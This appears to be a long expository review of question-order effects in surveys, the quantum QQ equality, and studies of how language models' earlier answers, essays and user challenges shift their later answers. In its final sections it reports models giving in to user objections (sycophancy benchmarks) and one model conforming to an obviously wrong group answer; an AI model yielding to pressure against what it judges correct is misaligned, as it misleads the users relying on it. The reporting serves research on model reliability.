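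Jordan and colleagues also asked people in three of the experiments whether their opinion had changed since the first question. About 70 percent gave the same answer twice. Among those whose answers changed, 39 percent reported the change correctly, half thought their opinion had stayed the same, and the rest reported a change in the wrong direction. Compared with the post-only design, the treatment effect was 54 percent smaller among people who correctly described whether and how their answers had changed, and 2 percent smaller among those who did not. At first sight, this looks like strong evidence that people who remember their answers stick to them.

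But Jordan and colleagues warn that the comparison may be misleading. People whose answers stayed the same can correctly say "about the same" without remembering anything. People whose answers moved because of the treatment are correct only if they noticed the change, and most didn't. The group with correct descriptions therefore has too few people whom the treatment affected, so the treatment's measured effect in that group would be smaller even if nobody cared about consistency.

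### When the biased estimate is closer

Jordan and colleagues still recommend repeated measurements for most experiments, because a slightly biased estimate can be closer to the truth than an unbiased but noisy one. For samples of the same size, repeated measurements cut the standard error by about half in the median comparison and by at least 31 percent in every comparison.

Root mean squared error is usually used to combine the two kinds of error. It is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error. Suppose a treatment's true effect is 0.10 and repeated measurement shrinks it to 0.08, a bias of −0.02. If the standard error is 0.015, the root mean squared error is √(0.02² + 0.015²) = 0.025. A post-only design with the same number of people has no bias but a standard error of 0.03, so its root mean squared error is 0.03, which makes it less accurate than the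 biased design.

A larger sample reduces the standard error but leaves the bias where it was, so the advantage eventually disappears:

| Sample size | Post-only error | Repeated-measures error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| 1.7 times as large | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 4 times as large | 0.015 | 0.021 |

If asking twice shrinks an effect by 20 percent and halves the standard error, the post-only design becomes more accurate once the true effect is more than about 4.3 times its post-only standard error. Most of the 18 comparisons pass that threshold, so a post-only design would probably have measured the size of those effects more accurately. These comparisons are not typical, however, because Jordan and colleagues chose experiments with large effects and had at least 1,300 post-only respondents for each one. Most researchers study weaker treatments with fewer people.

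Repeated measurements have a clearer advantage when the aim is only to find out whether a treatment works and in which direction. The effect shrinks by 20 percent but the noise falls by half, so the ratio of effect to noise is 1.6 times as high. A post-only experiment would need about two and a half times as many people to match this. In simulations by Jordan and colleagues with a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations and about 400 respondents, the post-only design detected the effect 52 percent of the time and the repeated-measures design 89 percent. With about 1,600 respondents, both designs almost always detected it, and their average errors were nearly equal.

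These calculations assume the same 20 percent reduction for every topic, but the reduction might be larger for sensitive ones. Someone who has just denied holding a prejudice may be especially reluctant to admit to it a few minutes later. None of the six experiments covered anything so sensitive, and Jordan and colleagues advise caution with such topics.

Dividing every repeated-measures estimate by 0.8 would not reliably correct the bias. In the example, it would turn 0.08 back into 0.10, but given the confidence interval for the average reduction, the corrected figure could be anywhere from 0.087 to 0.112, even before allowing for sampling error in the new experiment. The right correction for a single experiment is even more uncertain. Where people treat the second question as a chance to revise their answer, as McDonald and Hanmer found, dividing by 0.8 would make the estimate worse.

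## Order effects between two questions

Asking one question can also change the answer to a different one, even though there is no earlier answer to repeat. On 6 and 7 September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether Al Gore was. Half heard the Clinton question first, and half heard the Gore question first. When each question came first, 50 percent called Clinton honest and 68 percent called Gore honest, a gap of 18 points. When each came second, the figures were 57 and 60 percent, a gap of 3 points.

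The poll comes from a 2002 review by David Moore, which *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) analyses in detail. Moore called this pattern consistency. It is also known as assimilation, because the second answer moves toward the first. Moore thought it occurred because people saw the president and vice president as similar. Zaller and Feldman's theory could provide a further reason, which is that someone who has just thought about Clinton's faults may still have them in mind when rating Gore.

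In a contrast effect, the second answer moves away from the first. In March 1995, Gallup asked the same question about the Republican leaders Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole. Among people who answered yes or no, 48 percent called Gingrich honest when his name came first, and 41 percent did when it came second. For Dole, the figure rose from 69 percent in first position to 71 percent in second. The gap between the two men therefore grew from 21 points to about 31. Similarity does not help much to predict which effect will occur, since Gingrich and Dole were also close political colleagues.

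Two answers can also move in the same direction. In 1996, 54 percent of people said that many white people dislike black people if they had just been asked whether many black people dislike white people, compared with 42 percent otherwise. Agreement with the second statement rose similarly when the order was reversed. Some order effects are large. In a December 2008 poll described in *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory*, 88 percent of people were dissatisfied with the state of the country when they had just rated President Bush, compared with 78 percent otherwise. But Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, found no order effect when they asked 874 members of a German online panel about political solidarity with Germany and with Europe.

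### The QQ equality

Wang and Busemeyer used a quantum model to predict a regularity in how people combine their two answers, then tested the prediction on four Gallup polls and two laboratory experiments. These are the Gallup figures for people who answered yes or no to both questions:

| | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| No to both | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Clinton yes, Gore no | 4.5% | 2.5% |
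| Clinton no, Gore yes | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| Different answers | 22.1% | 22.5% |

Asking about Gore first increased the share of people who trusted both men and reduced the share who trusted neither. Yet the share who gave two different answers hardly changed. The quantum question equality, or QQ equality, is the claim that this share is the same in both orders. In symbols,

p_AB(yes, no) + p_AB(no, yes) = p_BA(yes, no) + p_BA(no, yes).

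Here p_AB(yes, no) is the chance of a yes to A and a no to B when A comes first, and p_BA(yes, no) is the chance of a yes to B and a no to A when B comes first. The difference q is the left side minus the right side, and it was −0.003 in the Clinton and Gore poll.

The close match was partly luck, because the standard error of q in that poll is nearly 3 percentage points. The evidence for the equality comes from many polls taken together. *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (Wang, Solloway and colleagues, 2014) reports tests on 70 national surveys, of 651 to 3,006 people each, and two laboratory experiments. The equality held closely across the 72 datasets, although order effects were significant in most of them.

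### Why a quantum model predicts it

If answering one question had no effect on the next, order would make no difference and the equality would hold trivially. In Wang and Busemeyer's model, order can matter but the equality must still hold. The model uses the mathematics of quantum theory without its physics. According to Inside Science, Wang's team does not claim that the brain is a quantum computer.

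Their model represents a person's belief as an arrow of length 1. Each question has two perpendicular axes, one for yes and one for no. The chance of a yes is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto the yes axis. Once the person answers, the arrow moves onto the axis for that answer. The next question's axes are at a different angle, so the chance of a yes to that question depends on the arrow's new position.

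In Wang and Busemeyer's illustration, the chance of a yes is 70 percent for Clinton and 96 percent for Gore when each is asked about first, and the two pairs of axes are 45 degrees apart. After either answer to the first question, the arrow lies at 45 degrees to both axes of the second, so the chance of a yes to the second question is 50 percent for both men, and the 26-point gap disappears. The chance of different answers to the two questions is also 50 percent in both orders, because the angle between the two pairs of axes is the same in either order.

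With more than two dimensions, the proof takes a little algebra. Let A and B now stand for projecting the arrow onto a yes to each question. Projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so AA = A. With question A first, the chance of two matching answers is the expected value of

ABA + (1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − A) = 1 − A − B + AB + BA.

Swapping A and B leaves the right side unchanged, so the order of the questions does not affect the chance that the two answers match or the chance that they differ. The model predicts this without fitting any parameters to the data, which is unusual in psychology.

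The two-dimensional version makes the stricter prediction that people switch answers equally often after a yes and after a no. The Gallup poll contradicts this. When the Clinton question came first, 8 percent of those who trusted Clinton then said no to Gore, while 38 percent of those who distrusted Clinton said yes to Gore. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci, 2015) similarly shows that data can satisfy the QQ equality and still fail the equations that the simplest quantum models must meet. Adding dimensions avoids this problem but makes the model more flexible.

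The equality failed in a poll about whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. People answered the two questions differently 34 percent of the time when the Rose question came first and 19 percent when the Jackson question did. Wang and Busemeyer point out that interviewers read out background information before each question, so something besides the earlier answer could have affected the later one. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) objects that the background could count as part of each question. The poll would then consist of two longer questions asked in both orders, and the equality should still hold.

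### A respondent who sometimes repeats

Ordinary probability can produce the same equality. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves this for a respondent who repeats the first answer with a fixed probability and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first.

Suppose people say yes to Clinton 50 percent of the time when that question comes first, and yes to Gore 68 percent of the time when that one does. Suppose also that they repeat their first answer on the second question 20 percent of the time, and otherwise answer it as if it had come first. If the Clinton question comes first, Gore's yes rate is 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.68, or 64.4 percent. If the Gore question comes first, Clinton's yes rate is 0.2 × 0.68 + 0.8 × 0.50, or 53.6 percent.

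| | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to the first question | 50% | 68% |
| Yes to the second question | 64.4% | 53.6% |
| Different answers | 40% | 40% |

The two answers can differ only when the respondent doesn't repeat the first answer, which is 80 percent of the time. The answers are then independent and differ with probability 0.50 × 0.32 + 0.50 × 0.68 = 0.5, whichever question comes first. Overall, they differ 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent of the time in both orders. The respondent therefore shows an order effect and satisfies the equality exactly, and no quantum mathematics is needed to model this.

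This simple model is too limited to explain human responses. It always pulls the second answer toward the first, so it can't produce the contrast effect for Gingrich and Dole or make both ratings rise. It also predicts larger order effects when the two questions' yes rates differ more, but Wang and colleagues (2014) found a correlation of only 0.04. But Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder (2018), in *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments*, developed a broader family of models with repeated choices. These models either guarantee the equality or make it very likely, and describe the data about as well as the quantum model does.

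Some models that break the equality are also hard to rule out with one poll. If the respondent in the example repeated 30 percent of yeses but 10 percent of noes, the two answers would differ 41.8 percent of the time with Clinton first and 38.2 percent with Gore first. That is a difference of 3.6 points, and its standard error in a poll of 1,000 people is about 3 points.

Tull and Ozawa (2026), in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, prove more generally that a classical model can reproduce essentially any data from questions asked in sequence, as long as answering can change the respondent's state. Order effects rule out only models in which answering leaves that state unchanged, so they are good evidence of measurement reactivity but poor evidence of quantum cognition.

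*Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (Moreira and de Barros, 2021) proposes a classical model in which people treat their own reflection on a question as evidence and update related beliefs. The model produces order effects, though not necessarily the QQ equality. Its formula predicts that a first question with a 50 percent yes rate has no effect on the next one. But in the Gallup poll, the Clinton question had that yes rate and lowered Gore's rating by 8 points.

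Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, argue that people usually repeat their answer to a question even after answering another one in between. This is a difficulty for the standard quantum model, which predicts that the question in between will make the original answer uncertain again if the two questions show order effects. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, tested this prediction with 325 people and 12 sets of issues, and report that the results support it. Such tests are hard to interpret because people may simply remember their first answer.

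Costello and Watts (2017) raise a different objection in *Mathematical invariants in people's probabilistic reasoning*. When people estimate several related probabilities, some of their errors cancel out and others don't. For example, their estimates for "A and B" and "A but not B" should add up to their estimate for A, but the total is about 0.26 too high. Costello and Watts show that random errors in memory would produce this pattern, while the quantum model would not.

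A failure of the equality wouldn't rule out a quantum model either. Lebedev and Khrennikov (2018), in *Quantum-like modeling of the order effect in decision making*, found that more general quantum measurements can violate it.

### The same test on a language model

Kang piloted the test on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with 18 pairs of questions. Ten came from old surveys, including the one on Clinton and Gore. Three were survey pairs with the names changed to others, such as Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, in case the model had memorized the published results. The other five were new.

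For each pair, Kang read the model's probabilities for the two permitted answers to the first question. Kang then made two copies of the conversation, inserted one answer into each as the committed answer, and read the probabilities for the second question. Multiplying these by the probability of the first answer in that copy gives the probability of each combination of answers without sampling. Kang repeated this with the questions in the opposite order. In the 13 pairs answered with A or B, Kang also swapped the letters, so that A meant "yes" in one run and "no" in the other.

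Averaged over both labellings, 5 pairs satisfied the equality to within 2 percentage points and 13 violated it. But the answers were nearly deterministic for 17 of the 18 pairs: the model put over 99 percent on one answer at more than half of the points where Kang read the probabilities. When Kang told the model to answer as an average American adult in the year of the original survey, 7 of the 8 pairs tested were still nearly deterministic, although the instruction moved q for one of them from −0.01 to −1.00.

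The labels also affected the results. For Clinton and Gore, q was −0.56 with one labelling and +0.92 with the other. In 4 of the 13 pairs, swapping the letters changed the conclusion about whether the equality held. The letters have no bearing on anyone's honesty, so a researcher who tested only one labelling could easily have mistaken a preference for a letter for an order effect.

### Why saturation matters

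A saturated model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. If it gives "yes" 99.9 percent, that figure describes how consistently one model picks "yes" under one set of instructions. It may have little to do with the share of people who would say yes.

Saturation also makes the QQ test nearly useless. In each order, a fully deterministic model's two answers either always match or never match, so q can only be −1, 0 or 1. Such a model would pass half the time even if coin tosses had fixed all its answers. In one of Kang's pairs, the model always said no to both questions in one order and said yes to both 39 percent of the time in the other. It passed because its two answers always matched, even though changing the order moved both yes rates by 39 points. The 39 percent is an average of about 68 percent with one labelling and 9 percent with the other.

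Saturation can hide an order effect too. Suppose an earlier question divides the odds of a yes by about 2.7. A model that starts at 50 percent falls to 27 percent, but one that starts at 99.9 percent falls only to 99.7 percent. The influence is equally strong in both cases, but the second result looks like no effect. If two answers start out almost equally likely, a modest influence can reverse which one is most probable and look like a dramatic change of opinion.

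Before comparing the probabilities with a survey, a researcher should therefore check how spread out they are and whether changing the labels alters them. Drawing many answers from the same saturated model doesn't help, because nearly all of them will be the same. Kang suggests combining different personas or models to imitate the variety of a population. But opposite errors can cancel out in an average, so the results for each persona or model still matter.

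Kang's pilot can't show how common saturation is, because it used one small model and forced it to answer with a single word or letter. Training a model to follow instructions may make its answers more decisive, but the pilot did not test this.

### Order effects in other models

Other tests suggest that models differ widely in how much question order affects them. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave four models personality questionnaires with the questions in random order, grouped by trait, or rotating between traits. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo gave stable results, as people do in similar tests. Results for Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B changed considerably, especially when questions about the same trait were grouped together. All four models are now old, and stability on a personality scale doesn't guarantee stability on political questions.

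Researchers have studied the order of answer options more widely than the order of questions. Jens Rupprecht and colleagues put World Values Survey questions to 18 models in 334,800 simulated interviews, and almost all the models favoured options near the end of the list. This bias can distort even the first answer in a conversation, when there is no earlier question to influence it. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, found that typos significantly changed the answers of all nine models tested, though typos don't affect people's answers in the same way. When a model's answer changes after the questions are reordered, the model may therefore be reacting to changed wording in its context in general. Comparing the result with the effect of an unrelated earlier question can help to check this.

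Some researchers try to use order effects instead of removing them. *SCBO* (2026) describes a method for predicting a person's survey answers that groups related questions in one prompt and arranges them from easy to hard. This may improve the predictions, but a good order for one model may not suit another. Order effects can come from internal features, which *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found to vary between models, training releases and system prompts.

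## How a model's earlier answer shifts its next one

Swapping two questions changes both their order and what the model has already said. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Marcus Armstrong isolates the effect of the earlier answer by keeping the questions in the same order and changing only the model's first reply, which is "Yes" in one conversation and "No" in the other. Any difference in how the model answers the next question must come from that word.

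Armstrong tested 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with between 0.5 billion and about 72 billion weights. Three were base models, trained only to predict text, and the other 19 were instruction-tuned, meaning they had been trained further to follow instructions. The questions covered 120 entities: 30 activities, 30 foods, 30 animals and 30 social groups. Each category had its own six yes-or-no questions. For chess, the questions were whether it is a sport, a game, physically demanding, an art form, mainly a hobby, and dangerous. Six questions form 30 ordered pairs, so the 120 entities give 3,600 pairs in total.

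For each pair, Armstrong instructed the model to answer in one word, as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. The first question followed, then a committed answer that Armstrong had inserted as the model's own reply, then the second question. Armstrong read the model's probabilities of answering yes and no to the second question, and repeated this with the opposite committed answer. The coupling of the pair is

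coupling = log-odds of Yes after a Yes − log-odds of Yes after a No,

where the log-odds is the natural logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. A probability of 50 percent has a log-odds of 0, and 73 percent has a log-odds of about 1.

In an invented example, a model is asked "Is chess a sport?" and then "Is chess mainly a hobby?" It says yes to the second question 40 percent of the time after a Yes to the first, and 70 percent of the time after a No. The log-odds are about −0.4 and 0.85, so the coupling, their difference, is −1.25. The negative sign means that a Yes to the first question makes a Yes to the second less likely, which is reasonable because a sport is less likely to be just a hobby.

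Log-odds are useful because they still show an influence when a model already puts nearly all its probability on one answer. When Armstrong asked the instruction-tuned models only the second question, they gave one answer at least 99 percent of the probability in about two-thirds of the pairs.

Coupling compares the model's next answer after a Yes with its next answer after a No, so it misses any effect of asking the question that is the same in both cases. For example, if just raising the subject of sport made "mainly a hobby" less likely by the same amount after either answer, the coupling would be zero.

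### Sizes and signs

Changing the first answer shifted the probability of a yes to the second question, with an average absolute change of 0.06 to 0.71 depending on the model. The average was below 0.2 in 20 of the 22 models and highest in Qwen3-0.6B, one of the two smallest. Because so many answers were saturated, an average of 0.1 probably combines many pairs that barely moved with some that moved a lot.

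The direction of the shift varied even more across models. The second answer moved toward the first in 12 percent of pairs for one model and 100 percent for another. For 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, it did so in fewer than half of the pairs.

We should expect a consistent respondent who agrees with one statement to become more likely to agree with some related statements and less likely to agree with others. Someone who calls a tomato a fruit will often deny that it is a vegetable, and someone who thinks most lawyers are honest will probably also find them trustworthy. Qwen3-0.6B, the model at 100 percent, became more likely to call a tomato a vegetable after calling it a fruit, so it seems to have been repeating a word rather than staying consistent with its earlier answer.

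The model at 12 percent, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, has the opposite problem. Five of the six questions about social groups are favourable, such as whether most members are honest, trustworthy or competent. Pairs of these favourable questions make up about a sixth of all pairs, and a consistent respondent's answers to them should nearly always move together. Only 12 percent of all pairs moved together, so the answers in some favourable pairs must have moved apart, as if calling lawyers honest had made the model less likely to call them trustworthy.

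When Armstrong told the same model to answer as a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent, the share of pairs in which its second answer moved toward the first rose from 12 to 81 percent. In the five other models Armstrong tested with both prompts, this share changed by at most about 17 percentage points. So at least one model's tendency to follow its earlier answers depends on the role the prompt gives it.

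### What the answer changes inside the model

As a model processes text, it represents each token by a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations, and updates them in a series of layers. Armstrong recorded the activations at the inserted answer and subtracted those for No from those for Yes:

commitment direction = activations at "Yes" − activations at "No".

Armstrong computed a commitment direction for each question from a conversation containing only that question. The more similar two questions' directions were, the more positive their coupling tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.43 to 0.85 across models. The correlation was still 0.27 to 0.68 after Armstrong controlled for similarity in the questions' wording and in the model's activations before answering, so these similarities don't fully explain the relationship.

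To test whether the directions cause the coupling, Armstrong averaged them into one direction for each model. While the model ran, Armstrong held the activations' component along that direction, in a band of layers, at its average value for ordinary text. This left at most 17 percent of the coupling in any model, whereas doing the same with a random direction left between 75 and 106 percent in the instruction-tuned models. A Yes about chess and a Yes about lawyers therefore affect later answers through largely the same internal change.

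If the change is nearly the same, something else must determine whether the second answer moves toward the first or away from it. Armstrong added a fixed step in the Yes direction to the conversations where the first answer was No, and checked which way the second answer moved. For some questions a yes became more likely, and for others less likely. This response predicted the coupling in most models, while the strength of the change that the first answer produced did not. Instruction tuning made the reversed response more common in all three models that Armstrong could compare before and after:

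| Model | Pairs in which the second answer moves toward the first | Questions for which a step toward Yes makes a yes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 93% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 48% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 63% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 44% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 74% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, tuned | 52% | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B, later tuned release | 12% | 96% |

Three comparisons are too few to show that tuning always has this effect. But the last two rows start from the same base model, so the details of the tuning matter.

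"Commitment" may be too strong a name for the direction Armstrong found. The direction separates "Yes" from "No", and it affects more than the influence of earlier answers. Removing it at every token made some models worse at predicting ordinary text. In Gemma-2-27B, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose fifteenfold. Leaving the first token alone avoided nearly all of this damage in 18 of the 19 instruction-tuned models. Even then, removing the direction reversed 40 percent of Qwen3-1.7B's answers and 34 percent of Qwen3-4B's when Armstrong asked each question without an earlier answer. In those models, the direction seems to carry part of a general tendency to say yes or no.

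The experiment also has no condition in which someone other than the model gives the first answer, so it can't show whether the model would respond differently to a "Yes" from the user.

### The trouble with inserted answers

All the questions were binary, and Armstrong switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that had it, so no model could reconsider before answering. The models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the mechanism changed with size even within this group. Ten attention heads (the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones) could transmit the whole effect in the three smallest instruction-tuned models, but the top ten transmitted only 28 to 40 percent of it in the two largest models.

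The test is also limited because Armstrong wrote the first answers. If a model would call chess dangerous once in a thousand conversations, half of the test for that question relies on an answer the model would almost never give.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, give reason to think it matters whether an earlier answer is the model's own. They had five instruction-tuned models each process their own and the other four models' replies to the same 20 prompts. They measured entropy, which is lower when a model concentrates its probability on fewer possible next tokens. Every model had lower entropy on its own replies than on any other model's. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no such difference. Across a wider set of instruction-tuned models, the gap was essentially absent at around 2 billion weights and largest at around 70 billion.

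Asvin G. and Lindsey trace part of this effect to surprise. After a token the model considered unlikely, its next predictions become less certain. An inserted answer could therefore produce a coupling unrelated to its meaning. Suppose the log-odds of a Yes to "Is chess a game?" are 7 after the expected No to "Is chess dangerous?". After a surprising Yes, the model might become less certain in general, and the log-odds might fall to 5. The coupling would be −2, though danger has no bearing on whether chess is a game. Some of Armstrong's negative couplings may have arisen this way. A researcher could check this by using only questions on which a model is divided, and comparing the effects of answers it generates with the effects of the same answers when inserted.

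### GPT-4o and the Putin essays

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested a larger commitment than a one-word answer by adapting dissonance experiments in which people argue against their own view. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, write an essay of about 600 words for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution. They then gave the model a task they described as unrelated, rating Putin on four seven-point scales, and told it to rely on its broad knowledge, not on the essay. To stop the ratings from affecting one another, they used branched probing, asking each question in its own copy of the conversation.

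In the first study, with 150 conversations, GPT-4o's ratings of Putin's leadership were 2.2 standard deviations higher after a favourable essay than after the control essay, and 1.8 lower after a critical one. Lehr and colleagues point out that effects in human experiments are much smaller. The comparison is not quite fair, because the standard deviation in a human experiment reflects how much people's opinions of Putin differ, whereas here it reflects how much one model's ratings vary between conversations. But the shift was also large in scale points. According to Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025), GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing to write a favourable essay than after choosing a critical one.

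The choice condition also comes from the human experiments, because dissonance theory predicts a larger shift in people who feel free to refuse. In a second study, with 900 conversations, Lehr and colleagues used half the prompts to demand a particular kind of essay. In the other half, they told GPT-4o that it could choose freely, but that they already had plenty of one kind and would find the other more useful. They had predicted that offering a choice would make no difference to a machine.

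Offering the model a choice about writing the essay widened the gap in ratings between favourable and critical essays by about a third, from 1.76 standard deviations of all the ratings to 2.32. Three-quarters of the larger gap was still present when the prompt required an essay. Harvard reports that the result held up in replications with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi.

Lehr and colleagues accept that praise for Putin in the context might raise GPT-4o's later ratings of him without any humanlike process. They argue that such an effect should not depend on whether the model had a choice. Because the effect did depend on choice, they conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of a human self, which they present as mimicry, not as evidence of consciousness. To check whether the essays were simply more persuasive when GPT-4o had a choice, they had another model, Claude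 3.5, rate them for quality and for how favourable they were to Putin. Adjusting for Claude's ratings barely changed the effect of choice.

### The critics

In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the first study three times with one change. GPT-4o wrote the essay in some conversations, and the user's message supplied it in others. The ratings shifted toward the essay in both cases. People don't normally need to reconcile their attitudes with an essay somebody else wrote, so Cummins and colleagues argue that dissonance is not needed to explain the shift.

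This is good evidence about the first study, but it doesn't test the second study's main claim. Lehr and colleagues had already accepted that text in the context could shift the ratings, and their case for a humanlike process depended on the extra effect of choice. Their critics varied who wrote the essay but not whether the model had a choice. A shift in both conditions also doesn't show that authorship is irrelevant, since the model's ratings could shift after any essay but shift more after its own.

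Cummins and colleagues also raise a more general objection that does apply to the second study. A conversation affects a model's answers only through the model's context, and small changes in wording can have large effects that no human would expect. A prompt that offers a choice differs from a command in many words. The difference in ratings shows that some of those words matter, but not that they matter because the model represents itself as having chosen. The replications with other leaders make the effect more credible but do not establish its cause.

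In their *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say that they never claimed more than mimicry and that new data invalidate the critics' evidence.

Having a choice made no significant difference to people in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, a 39-laboratory experiment by David Vaidis and colleagues. This makes the choice effect in GPT-4o seem even stranger, because the model fits the textbook description of people better than the people in that experiment did. Perhaps it learned the pattern from its training data, which must include many accounts of dissonance experiments and their results.

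*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) shows that naming a famous experiment in the prompt can change how a model responds. In Solomon Asch's conformity studies, people often agreed with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. When Bose gave the task to the open model gpt-oss-120B without naming the experiment, the model never went along with the group. When the prompt said that this was a replication of Asch's experiment, the model conformed 83 percent of the time, sometimes after stating the correct answer. Two Llama models almost never conformed with either prompt.

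Bose's results only partly support the textbook explanation. Lehr and colleagues presented their task as a collection of essays, so GPT-4o would have had to recognise the experiment from its setup. In Bose's test, the classic setup was not enough without the name. But Bose did not test dissonance or GPT-4o, and a different model might detect subtler cues.

### A drive for consistency or a prediction about text

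Evidence that context affects a model's answers isn't enough to determine whether the model has a drive for consistency. A model with such a drive should treat its own statements differently from the same words written by somebody else, and it should adjust its later answers to fit what its own statements mean.

A model can appear consistent without any drive to be consistent. People who call politicians honest usually also call them trustworthy, and a model trained on human writing can learn this. When Armstrong prompts the model to answer as a randomly selected adult, a Yes to the first question is evidence about which adult it is supposed to be. A good predictor should then raise the probability of a Yes to the second. Likewise, a high rating of Putin is more likely in a text that begins by praising him, whoever wrote it.

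Armstrong's results don't fit a general drive for consistency. Such a drive would make a model less likely to call a food a vegetable after calling it a fruit, and more likely to call a profession trustworthy after calling it honest. The model at 100 percent doesn't show the first effect, and the model at 12 percent doesn't show the second for at least some pairs. A model that predicted human respondents well would show both effects, so these two models aren't simply predicting people well either. Their earlier answers influence later ones in ways that depend on training and the prompt, and often have little to do with what the answers mean.

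There is better evidence that authorship matters. The entropy results show that at least some instruction-tuned models respond differently to text they wrote, although Cummins and colleagues say that GPT-4o does not meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's. The difference could arise simply because a model's own phrasing is predictable to it, and it doesn't show that the model defends what it said. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing that. When the researchers asked a factual question again, showing a model its earlier answer made it much less likely to change that answer, but not when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. Even this effect could be a pattern learned from human conversations, in which people tend to stand by what they have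 said.

Ordinary conditioning on text best explains most of GPT-4o's shift, because the shift also appears when the user supplies the essay and when the model has no choice. The extra effect of choice seems to be real, but its cause is unclear. An experiment could test the cause by combining the two designs. Researchers would give the model either the choice prompt or the command, then either let it write the essay or have the user supply one that the model had written in an earlier conversation. If choice increased the shift even when the user supplied the essay, the wording of the prompt would be enough to explain the extra effect. If choice mattered only when the model had just written the essay, Lehr and colleagues would have a much stronger case.

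## Asking a model the same question again

When a researcher repeats a question, the model can simply copy its earlier answer, which it usually can't do when the next question is different. Yet models often change their answers when someone asks again. Some of these changes are random, some come from having the first answer in the context, and some come from what the user says when asking. Researchers can separate these causes only if they keep three procedures apart:

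| Procedure | What the context contains at the second request | What a changed answer may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | Only the question, in a new conversation | Random variation |
| Neutral repeat | The first answer, then the same question | Random variation and the first answer |
| Challenge | The first answer, then a doubt, objection or opinion | Random variation, the first answer and the user's remark |

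Suppose a chatbot says "legal in most cases" about abortion in 80 percent of fresh conversations and "illegal in most cases" in the rest. Two independent runs then disagree 32 percent of the time. If repeating the question neutrally in the same conversation changes the answer only 10 percent of the time, the first answer is making the second more likely to match it. Now suppose the answer changes 32 percent of the time when the user says "I don't think that's right". The neutral repeat is the right comparison because only the user's remark is different. By that comparison, the challenge more than triples the rate of change, although a comparison with independent runs would suggest it had no effect.

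### Why "are you sure?" is not a neutral repeat

People rarely ask "are you sure?" about an answer that looks right to them. Suppose 80 of a model's 100 answers are right, and users ask "are you sure?" after 10 percent of the right answers and 30 percent of the wrong ones. That is 8 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so an answer they question has a 57 percent chance of being right. An ideal reasoner should therefore become less confident on hearing the question, even though the user has given no argument. It should still keep its answer, which remains more likely right than wrong.

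A bare repeat may also hint at doubt, but it can have more innocent explanations, such as a user checking that the model is consistent. When a benchmark asks "are you sure?" after every answer, the question is no evidence of whether the answer was right. But nothing in the conversation shows that the question is asked every time, so some of the switching that the benchmark counts as a failure might be a sensible response to ordinary users.

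A challenge carries more information if it also names an alternative. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) examined this in SycEval, a benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency of models to give in to users. SycEval reported that models give in more often when the user objects before the model answers than after. But in the two mildest versions of the test, only the early objection named an answer. Gupta and colleagues added a late objection that also named one, and tested three small open models. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched it by 14 to 49.5 percentage points. Part of this increase may be mechanical, because a model that abandons its answer without being told an alternative may pick a wrong answer other than the one being counted. When both objections named an answer, the models gave in less often to the early one in three of five comparisons,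 the reverse of SycEval's result.

### Hiding a model's first answer

Kumaran and colleagues tested how seeing its first answer affects a model's final answer. They asked models which of two latitudes was right for a given city, then asked for a final answer in the same conversation. They left the first answer in the context in some conversations and replaced it with "xx" in others. The second request also included another model's advice, which agreed with the first answer, contradicted it, or was blanked out in the same way. The table shows how often the final answer differed from the first.

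| Model and advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, no advice | about 12% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, no advice | 35.2% | 0.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B, opposing advice | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o, opposing advice | 87.9% | 83.8% |
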